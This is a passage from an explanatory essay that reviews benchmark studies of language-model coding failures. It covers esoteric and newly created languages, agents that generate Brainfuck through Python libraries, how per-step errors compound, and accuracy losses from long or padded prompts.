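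The output is "U" instead of 12. Sharma and Chopra list the output as a character with code 60, which does not follow from the language's rules. The loop adds correctly, but it adds the code of a digit to the code of a space. To pass, a program must skip the space, convert characters to numbers, allow for minus signs, spread large totals over several cells, and convert the answer back into digits. One of the six tests is 999 plus 1, and a single cell cannot hold the total. In a later study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved this problem, which is labeled easy, with a Brainfuck program about 24,500 characters long.

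Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting the models. The best let a model revise its program up to five times. Before each revision, an interpreter ran the program and returned the input, expected output and actual output for every test. GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems this way, which is the 11.2% in the first table. No model solved anything above the easiest tier in any of the five languages with any of the prompts. More attempts without feedback hardly helped. In a separate run on Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 5.0% and its pass@8 was 8.8%.

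Showing the models three solved examples in the target language also made little difference. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 points, but in their detailed results the models solved only five more problems out of 2,000, or 0.25 points. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. In an early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, they concluded that examples mainly activate what a model has already learned and do not teach it anything new.

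The examples in the prompts raise a doubt about that conclusion. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples do not reveal solutions to test problems, but the three they list for each language are all problems from the test's easiest tier. If they also scored the models on those three, a model could have reached 3.8% by copying from its prompt, yet scores were lower than that in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language. Training coverage would not explain well why a model failed to copy a program that was in its prompt.

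Examples in the prompt can help a model when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

### Whether rarity explains the failures

On the first *EsoLang-Bench* web page, in March 2026, Sharma and Chopra presented the low scores as evidence that code generation relies on memorized training data rather than genuine reasoning about programs. In their May revision, they more carefully describe the gap as a failure to transfer problem-solving to unfamiliar languages, and concede that proving the cause would take an artificial language whose presence in the training data researchers could control. In an early abstract, they estimated that the benchmark's languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python.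 In the revision, they instead report 340 to over 60,000 times fewer repositories.

The scores do not follow rarity closely. By Sharma and Chopra's own counts, Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet Befunge-98 had the highest scores and Whitespace scored zero. They divide the languages into two groups by coverage, with Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the better covered. In those two, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but often gave the wrong output, while in the other three, 70–100% of its programs failed before they could start. Since the less covered group includes Whitespace, the groups seem to reflect how awkward the syntax is to write more than how common the language is.

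Whitespace scores are an especially doubtful measure of coverage. The models kept adding visible text, such as an introductory sentence, and the interpreter rejected the programs. Under the usual rules of Whitespace, which Sharma and Chopra also give, an interpreter ignores visible characters. These programs would probably have failed even with a more lenient interpreter, because the spaces between English words count as commands. Still, a model that keeps adding visible text may have learned more of the language than a score of zero suggests.

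These languages are also difficult by design. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and found new mathematical results. That reply is weak, because those problems mostly require finding an idea, whereas a Brainfuck program requires thousands of small steps without a mistake. If a model got each character right 99.99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would write a 24,500-character program correctly only about 9% of the time. This estimate is rough, because real errors aren't independent and much of such a program is repetition, but a model could know Brainfuck well and still fail often.

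To check that the problems were solvable, one of the researchers wrote solutions to most of them in all five languages, using only the documentation the models received. But the researcher could test each solution with an interpreter, while the models in the basic setup had to write a correct program without running it. Ordinary programmers were not tested.

The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have lowered the scores. Sharma and Chopra chose it so that even long programs would fit, but for a reasoning model such a limit usually covers the intermediate steps as well as the answer. GPT-5.4 was running at its highest reasoning setting, so it could have used many of its tokens on reasoning before writing the program. Counting the responses that reached the limit would show how much this mattered.

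### Gleam and MoonBit

A better test of coverage would use languages that are rare only because they are new. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) uses two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam had its first stable release in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler became available in December 2024. Both are practical, general-purpose languages that resemble established ones, with named variables, functions and ordinary numbers. Among the tested models with a published training cutoff, the latest cutoff was March 2024. Before then, GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit repositories.

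Giagnorio and colleagues translated three sets of problems into both languages: HumanEval, MBPP and McEval-Hard, a set of 227 harder problems that they assembled themselves. They ran four models ten times on every problem, in these two languages and seven others. The table gives pass@1 on McEval-Hard for three of the models. (The repository counts cover all public repositories, so they aren't comparable with the labeled ones above.)

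| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% | 70.6% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% | 72.6% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% | 31.6% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% | 48.4% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% | 33.0% |
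| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

With the fourth model, Qwen 3 32B, included, the scores were 59–89% for the two common languages, 27–84% for the five rarer ones and 0–1% for the two new ones. Deliberately awkward language design can't explain the failures, because neither Gleam nor MoonBit was designed as a puzzle.

Among languages with coverage between Python's and Racket's, more coverage did not always mean better results. Three of the four models did better in Lua than in R, which has almost twice as many repositories, perhaps because Lua looks more like Python. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 84% of the problems in Haskell but 69% in Lua, which has more than three times as many repositories. Reasoning seems to have made up for thin coverage as long as the model had learned the language to some extent. In Gleam, which it had hardly learned,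 o3-mini had the lowest score of the four models.

The errors fit this explanation. In the established languages, usually fewer than 10% of the failed programs had syntax errors, though in Java about 30% did. In Gleam and MoonBit, syntax errors accounted for about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. The models may well have known how to solve the problems, since they solved most of the same problems in Python, but they couldn't write the solutions in a form that the compiler would accept.

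The models did better on easier problems by borrowing from languages they knew. They solved between 5% and 20% of the HumanEval and MBPP problems in the new languages. One of these problems is to calculate the volume of a cube in MoonBit. The prompt already contains the function's first line, and the rest, `return l * l * l`, would be the same in Java or Rust, so solving it shows little about whether a model knows MoonBit.

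The comparison with EsoLang-Bench is incomplete because Giagnorio and colleagues' basic prompts contained only the problem and the function's first line, with no documentation. The 0–1% scores therefore measure what the models already knew, not whether they could learn from an explanation. In a separate test, adding relevant parts of the official documentation raised GPT-4o's score on McEval-Hard from 1.0% to 2.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 6.1% in MoonBit. Providing five solved examples similar to the problem instead raised the scores to 1.2% and 8.1%. The gains were much larger on easy problems, where five examples raised o3-mini's score on HumanEval in MoonBit from 7% to 39%. These results contradict any general claim that models cannot learn a language from examples in the prompt, though scores on hard problems stayed low.

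More training helped most. Giagnorio and colleagues collected almost all the recent public code they could find in the two languages and added the official documentation, for a total of 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. They removed files containing functions with the same names as those in the test and checked the rest for overlapping text. The table shows the results for versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on McEval-Hard.

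| Training | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning on functions paired with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training on whole files and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training, plus transferred instruction-following | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The last row needs some explanation. Further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to the base model, the version from before the developer's instruction training. They then restored the missing ability by arithmetic on the models' parameters:

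new model = base model after further pre-training + (instruction model − base model)

This is equivalent to adding the changes from further pre-training to the instruction model, so the first and last rows compare that model with and without the effect of extra Gleam or MoonBit text. The rise from 0.4% to 26.1% is the most direct evidence that missing training data caused the failures, because the language, the problems and the original model stayed the same. In MoonBit, the new model scored about as well as the original did in Racket.

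All the models in this study are now old, and later ones have had far more Gleam code to learn from. GitHub had five times as many Gleam repositories in July 2025 as in March 2024. Newer models will score differently, but the same problem will recur with each new language and with any language a company keeps private.

### Agents that could run their programs

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, returned to EsoLang-Bench to test coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. In each of the other four languages, an agent worked through all 80 problems in one long session. It could run programs without limit and keep its files from one problem to the next. It could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and the only feedback on each submission was how many of the six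 hidden tests it passed.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first row shows GPT-5.4 in the earlier experiment, with up to five rounds of interpreter feedback but no agent.

| System | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, feedback only | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
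| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini agent | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 agent | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 16 of 320 problems in the earlier experiment and 319 in the later one, though the languages were just as rare. The earlier setup even showed it the expected outputs, which gave it more information about the tests. But the two experiments differed in several other ways. In the later one, the agents could run far more trials, and their instructions included short recipes, such as how to copy a number from one Brainfuck cell to another.

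The order of difficulty among the languages also changed with agents. Whitespace, in which no model had succeeded at all, became the easiest for all six agents. Brainfuck, by far the most common of the four on GitHub, had the lowest or joint-lowest score for five of them. The remaining differences in difficulty evidently come from the design of the languages, not from how rarely they appear on GitHub.

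The results were stable: two further sessions for each agent and language never changed the number of solved problems by more than two. Moving Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to a different harness, OpenCode, lowered their scores by at most two problems per language. The Kimi result is less certain because the paper lists the model's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model.

The agents' scores differ much more here than on ordinary tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where all six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Some of that similarity may come from familiar projects and memorized fixes, but the comparison can't show how much because the two tests also require different skills.

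In March, Sharma and Chopra reported that an agent in the Codex harness scored 13.8% on Brainfuck. In June, GPT-5.4 scored 98.8% in the same harness. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from a stronger model and how much from the new setup, in which an agent could build on its earlier work.

### Writing programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves. They ran the result in the interpreter and corrected the Python when something went wrong. The instructions didn't suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*.

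Opus 4.6 wrote its solutions to the first three Brainfuck problems directly in Brainfuck, and none was longer than 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers. Opus 4.6 again wrote a program directly, this time with 1,884 characters, but it failed, so the model wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck code. The library generated the 24,500-character program mentioned earlier, which passed all six tests. Opus 4.6 used the same library for the problems that followed.

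The library handles the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck so error-prone. A simplified version might contain three functions:

- *move_to(cell)* writes as many `>` or `<` as it takes to reach the cell, and records the new position.
- *clear(cell)* moves to the cell and writes `[-]`, which subtracts one until the cell is zero.
- *add(a, b)* moves to a, writes `[-`, moves to b, writes `+`, returns to a and writes `]`.

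If a is cell 0 and b is cell 3, *add* produces `[->>>+<<<]`. If the model later needs another cell in between, b becomes cell 4 and Python generates `[->>>>+<<<<]` wherever the addition occurs. Someone editing the Brainfuck by hand would have to find and change each occurrence. Opus 4.6 built larger functions from such pieces, including arithmetic that stores each decimal digit in its own cell and can therefore handle numbers above 255.

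Whitespace suits this method even better. A model that struggles to write invisible characters can write "push 72" in Python and have a function convert it to Whitespace. The logs in Sharma and colleagues' paper show that Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line generator before attempting the first problem, although they write on their summary page that the agents solved Whitespace without building one. The generator probably explains much of the jump from 0% to 100%.

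Agents that write generators could simply be better agents in general, so Sharma and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether the generators caused the success. First, they required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. These drops are too large to be chance, but they may overstate the effect of the generators, because the researchers enforced the rule by taking away the agents' shell, which an agent can also use for other things, such as running many tests at once.

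Generators written in other familiar languages worked about as well as those in Python, although Rust seems to have lowered Opus 4.6's score somewhat. Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems with generators in Python, 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 79, 77 and 79 respectively.

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether weaker agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. They gave three of these agents written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, including how to organize a generator and store large numbers. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working helper code, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

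| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents' main problem was not a lack of ideas. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided score on Brainfuck. The library handles much of the hardest work, including decimal arithmetic and number printing, so Sonnet 4.6 only had to combine pieces that were already debugged, which Haiku 4.5 could not do.

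The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only helper code Sharma and colleagues list for that language is a small simulator for checking programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. Perhaps the simulator's code made the rules clearer than the documentation did, or made it easier to test many inputs at once. Whatever the reason, missing parts for a generator can't fully explain the weaker agents' failures.

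More interpreter runs helped only some of the agents. Sharma and colleagues limited the number of runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no limit. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both languages and Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom regardless of the limit. Using more tokens doesn't explain the differences either. Opus 4.6 solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6, because a library reduces the tokens needed for each later problem.

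### Reasoning about the language or avoiding it

To some extent, these agents avoided Brainfuck by turning each problem back into a Python problem. The generator lets the model work with named variables and functions, which it handles well, while the computer tracks the pointer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of a 24,500-character Brainfuck program by itself, and the results from writing Brainfuck directly suggest that it usually can't.

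But a generator works only if every piece of Brainfuck it produces is correct, and the model has to write those pieces itself. To write *add*, it has to work out that the loop ends when the first cell reaches zero, that the pointer must be back at that cell when the loop repeats, and that the loop erases the first number. This is reasoning about Brainfuck's semantics, in small parts that the model can test one at a time. Human programmers do much the same when they write a compiler so that nobody has to write machine code, and most people would say that those programmers understand the machine.

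The agents' choice of method also depended on the language. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 had to check in Brainfuck whether one string was a rotation of another. The usual method is to write the first string twice and search for the second inside it. Opus 4.6 considered this, noted that this search is hard in Brainfuck, and compared every rotation instead.

Even the agents that had to write Brainfuck directly did much better than the models without a workspace. Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 problems, and only 20 are in the easiest tier, so it must have solved at least seven harder ones. GPT-5.4 must have solved at least nine. In the earlier experiment, no model had solved any problem above the easiest tier. Those zeros therefore came partly from the test conditions and were poor evidence that models could not reason about these languages.

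None of this shows that an agent can learn an entirely new language. Brainfuck dates from 1993, and explanations of it are easy to find online, as are programs that translate other languages into it. Its rules, and even the idea of generating it, could have come from training. Sharma and colleagues make no claim that the languages were new to the models, and they suggest building one that would be. (The alternative is to alter the rules of a familiar language, as Wu and colleagues did with ThonPy.)

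A company with its own internal language is in a similar position to the inventors of MoonBit, because models have little public code in the language to learn from. If the language has an interpreter that an agent can run, a strong agent may be able to build the tools it lacks, and a tested library of helper functions could help a weaker agent more than a page of advice. This works best if only the program's behavior matters. A 24,500-character Brainfuck program that adds two numbers is too hard for people to maintain, and the company's programmers might find generated code in their internal language just as hard to read. If people have to read and edit the code, or if the agent has no safe way to run it, the results for Gleam and MoonBit are a better guide, and the company would probably need to train a model on its own code.

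## Longer instructions and longer prompts

Even in a familiar language, a model can fail because a prompt is long. The prompt may ask for more steps, such as twenty changes to a file instead of two, or it may contain more text to read, such as a whole project when the bug is in one function. Each added step is another chance to make a mistake, even if the model can do each step separately. Irrelevant text should not affect accuracy, so if adding it makes accuracy fall, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

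### Thirteen string operations

To test Codex on instructions with more steps, Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple operations on a string of text, such as converting it to lowercase, removing every letter e and reversing the order of the words. Each operation had a one-line English description and a matching line of Python. The researchers joined several descriptions into a docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function, and had Codex-12B write the code. Joining the matching lines of Python in the same order always gives a correct solution, so a longer chain requires no new idea.

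The order of the instructions matters. Suppose the docstring describes two steps, converting a string to lowercase and then capitalizing every other letter. "Code" becomes "code" and then "CoDe". A program that reverses the steps returns "code" and fails.

Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 3 with each added operation. Chen and colleagues call this uncharacteristic of a human programmer, who should manage a chain of any length after managing a chain of two. They assume this rather than measure it, and people do skip items on long lists. Still, it is hard to imagine one more operation lowering a competent programmer's pass rate that much.

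Ambiguous instructions may have caused some of the failures. For the instruction to remove every third character, the reference solution removes the first, fourth and seventh. It turns "abcdef" into "bcef", while most people would probably expect "abde". The instruction to make every other character uppercase doesn't specify where to start. Longer chains are more likely to include one of these two operations, which would lower the pass rate as chains grow. But the effect is too small to explain the result. Even if Codex failed every chain containing an ambiguous operation, the pass rate would fall by a factor of only about 1.2 per added operation, assuming the researchers drew each operation at random.

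Codex also confused variables when a docstring mentioned several of them. In one example, a function should take four numbers, x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. Codex calculated y + 3 and x − 4 but never used the results. It didn't subtract anything from w, and it returned z times w. If x is 5, y is 1, z is 2 and w is 6, the function should return 1 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 16, but Codex's version returns 12. Each line looks like part of a reasonable solution, so this kind of mistake is easy to miss. Confusing variables can't explain the string results, though, because those programs have only one variable.

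### How small error rates add up

Let p₁ be the chance that a model gets the first step right, p₂ the chance that it gets the second right after getting the first right, and so on. The chance of getting all n steps right is the product of these:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If errors are independent and every step is equally hard, each factor is the same number p, and

P(n) = pⁿ

Each added step then multiplies the pass rate by p. A 2.5-fold drop per step means p is 0.4, so five more steps reduce the pass rate to 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of its starting value. (A factor of 2 would leave 3%, and a factor of 3 would leave 0.4%.) The table shows the results for higher values of p.

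| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes nearly all short tasks but fails most 100-step tasks. Cutting its error rate per step to a tenth lets it do about ten times as many steps with the same reliability. On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, this would raise its score from 37% to 90%, although its accuracy per step would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

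A steady decline like the one in the Codex test is consistent with both reasoning and pattern matching, but its steepness is more informative. If Codex could carry out a typical operation in isolation much more than 40% of the time, then adding that operation to a chain lowered the success rate by more than the operation's own difficulty would explain, so chaining itself must have caused some of the errors.

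Codex-12B was far weaker than today's models, so its factor of 2 to 3 per step shouldn't be applied to them. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tests a related kind of overload by putting two unrelated problems into one prompt and asking reasoning models to solve both. The programming problems came from a version of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 contest-style tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B solved 87% of these problems when it received them one at a time and 78% when it received them in pairs. The problems were unrelated, so under the simple formula its accuracy on each should have stayed at 87%, which would make both answers right about 76% of the time. With 78% accuracy on each, the formula gives about 61%. Here p fell as the request grew, so an estimate of p from short requests would be too high for long ones.

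The other model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 89% on single problems, but when problems were paired it scored 51% on the first and 86% on the second. A difference that large probably has some cause besides weaker reasoning. On paired olympiad mathematics problems, where each answer is a short expression, the same model scored 63.8% on the first and 64.3% on the second. It may have had trouble fitting two complete programs into one response, or the grader may have had trouble finding the first program.

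The number of steps isn't always obvious from the prompt. A model predicting a program's output can need hundreds of steps to work through a three-line loop.

### The same task with filler

The cleanest way to measure the effect of prompt length is to add irrelevant text to an unchanged task. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using HumanEval and tests of arithmetic and general knowledge. They put the information needed for the answer at the beginning of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

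A model might fail on such a prompt only because it can't find the relevant part. To check this, the researchers separately asked each model to recite the information and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct. With essays as filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B still recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2%. As the prompts grew longer, Mistral-7B got better at reciting HumanEval problems but worse at solving them.

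Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also used blank spaces as filler. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that x3 couldn't be calculated because x2 was unknown. The model had found the information and completed the first step, but failed to use the result.

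The researchers also blocked the network from using the filler tokens, so the prompt differed from a short one only in the distance between the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. It also fell when the information came directly before the question. Neither distraction nor failed retrieval can easily explain all of these results.

For programming, however, the effect on the stronger models was small. This table gives their HumanEval scores with different numbers of spaces.

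| Model | No filler | 7,500 spaces | 15,000 spaces | 30,000 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 90.2% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

(Du and colleagues list the same numbers for Claude on one of the arithmetic tasks, probably because of a copying error. The numbers fit a test of exactly 164 problems, so they most likely belong to HumanEval.)

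At 30,000 spaces, the models lost between 1.8 and 4.8 points, or three to eight problems each, which could partly be chance. Gemini lost the most with the least filler, which length can't explain. Some of the larger drops on other tasks also seem to have causes other than weaker reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so a score this low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which may be a reaction to an input as unusual as thousands of consecutive spaces.

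All of these models are now old. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the software company Chroma, also found that accuracy declined unevenly as prompts grew longer, on deliberately simple tasks that included copying out a series of repeated words. Chroma sells tools for choosing what goes into a prompt, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the result agrees with Du and colleagues' finding.

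### Shorter reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues found a different effect in newer reasoning models. They paired problems, put Shakespeare's plays before a problem, or gave the problem as the second message of a conversation in which the model had already solved an unrelated one. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, where they limited the input to 32,000 tokens for Qwen and 28,000 for gpt-oss.

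| What came before the problem | Qwen3.5-27B, correct | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b, correct | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| Shakespeare | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
| An unrelated problem and its answer | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |

With Shakespeare in the prompt, the models wrote 24% and 33% less reasoning but lost only one or two points of accuracy, which could be chance. Much of the reasoning they left out was apparently unnecessary for these problems. With the earlier exchange in the prompt, both models lost six points and Qwen wrote 73% less reasoning, even though one problem and its answer are probably much shorter than 28,000 tokens of plays. The kind of text therefore seems to matter as well as the amount. After giving one answer, a model may treat the next problem as part of a conversation that calls for quick replies,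 but the experiment doesn't test this.

To find out what the models were leaving out, the researchers examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems. Without filler, it wrote 3,421 tokens on average and reached its first possible answer after 797. With filler, it wrote 2,375 tokens and reached its first possible answer after 698. Most of the lost reasoning came after the first answer, where the model normally checks its work.

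They confirmed this by taking nearly finished reasoning, deleting the last 64 tokens and having the model write them again with different amounts of filler in the prompt. Without filler, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of filler, it did so 46% of the time and was about half as likely to write "wait", which often introduces a check of earlier work. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the filler must have caused the difference.

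Less checking should do more harm on hard problems, and scores did fall further on the olympiad mathematics problems. Adding Shakespeare to the prompt lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 74.5% to 67.8% and gpt-oss-120b's from 73.8% to 64.0%. When the researchers ran gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B 50 times on each of a selection of these problems, the loss was concentrated in those of medium and high difficulty. The effect on LiveCodeBench may therefore be small only because most of its problems are fairly easy for these models. Replacing Shakespeare with proofs of mathematical lemmas made little difference, so the filler doesn't have to be as out of place as Shakespeare to have this effect.

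Shorter reasoning seems to explain only part of the models' drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until it reasoned at nearly its usual length. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the training increased its reasoning from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, but its accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%. Without the earlier conversation, it scored 96.1%.

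Asking for more effort didn't solve the problem either. When told to be as thorough as possible, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without filler, so filler still cut its reasoning in half. Removing the filler helped more. When the researchers had Gemma 4 31B continue the same reasoning and check its work again, it scored 71.8% on the olympiad problems with the filler removed and 68.3% with the filler left in.

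Du and colleagues' remedy works similarly. They had the model recite the relevant information, then put the recitation into a new, short prompt with the question. This raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4% on RULER, a set of long-context tests on which it already did well. Written reasoning also helps models find information. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes searches in long texts that models fail when they answer directly but can complete if they reason for long enough. A long prompt that discourages reasoning could make such searches fail too.

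### Long prompts made of code

In practice, coding tools usually add other files from the same project to the prompt. These files make the prompt longer, but the model may need some of them. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off by hiding the expected result in a project's own automated tests and asking models to fill it in. The answer usually depends on code in several files. In one condition, the prompt included 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of files chosen by keyword search. In another, it included up to 10,000 tokens from exactly the files that the test uses.

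| Model | Exactly the right files | Search, 10,000 tokens | Search, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

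Tripling the amount of code changed the scores by between −2.6 and +4.3 points. Length may still have had an effect, because a larger selection is more likely to include the files a model needs, and that benefit may have hidden the harm from irrelevant files. Choosing the right files had a much clearer effect, raising scores by 8.5 to 14.8 points over the shorter search.

The number of files in a prompt may affect accuracy, regardless of their total length. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) increased the number of documents while keeping prompt length fixed, which reduced the accuracy of most models by up to 20%. The test questions were about ordinary text, but a prompt made of many small files could cause the same difficulty.

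Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, tested models on much longer prompts, from 32,000 to about a million tokens of code. They asked questions about projects in Python, Java and COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use. The models either chose one of four answers or wrote their own, which another language model graded. The Java results are the most useful for studying length, because the researchers asked the same 114 questions at each length.

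| Model | Four options, 32,000 tokens | Four options, 128,000 | Own answer, 32,000 | Own answer, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 74.6% | 61.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.6% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 59.6% |

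For all six models, removing the options at 32,000 tokens lowered scores more than making the prompt four times as long, though the smaller Mistral Small was an exception. The two Gemini models could also handle a million tokens. With options, they scored 80.7% and 78.1% at that length, close to their scores on the shortest prompts.

Maharaj and colleagues conclude that models recognize answers better than they can work them out from the code. On the Python questions at 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% with multiple-choice options and 42.5% without them. Guessing explains part of this gap. If the model could answer 42.5% of the questions unaided and guessed the rest from four options, it would score about 57%. The other 23 points would support the conclusion if they came from ruling out implausible options or matching their wording to the code. But they could also come from a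 strict grader rejecting correct answers that were worded differently. A developer who asks about an unfamiliar project doesn't supply possible answers, so the scores without options are the better guide to ordinary use.

Length seems to have mattered more for one set of COBOL questions, about the code that calculates US Medicare payments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its own answers, it was right 62.3% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 32.0% at 512,000, while its multiple-choice score stayed above 92% at every length. But the questions differed at each length, and its written answers were right 71.4% of the time at 256,000 tokens, so the questions with the longest prompts may have been harder.

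The position of the relevant code also affected accuracy. When Maharaj and colleagues inserted the necessary code at different points in 128,000 tokens of Java, Llama 3.1 405B answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with the code at the start, 58.8% with it in the middle and 64.0% with it at the end. Du and colleagues had put the relevant information at the start because earlier research suggested that models find it most easily there. It seems safer to leave unnecessary files out of a long prompt and put the most important code last.

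### Rewriting Bun

Agents completed some enormous jobs in 2026, although these experiments might suggest that models can't be trusted with them. One example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work.

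The formula above would all but rule this out, because it assumes that every mistake is final. If each line were one step and the model got 99.99% of them right, the chance of no mistakes in 535,000 lines would be less than one in a billion trillion. The same error rate means about 54 wrong lines, which a project can survive if someone finds and fixes them.

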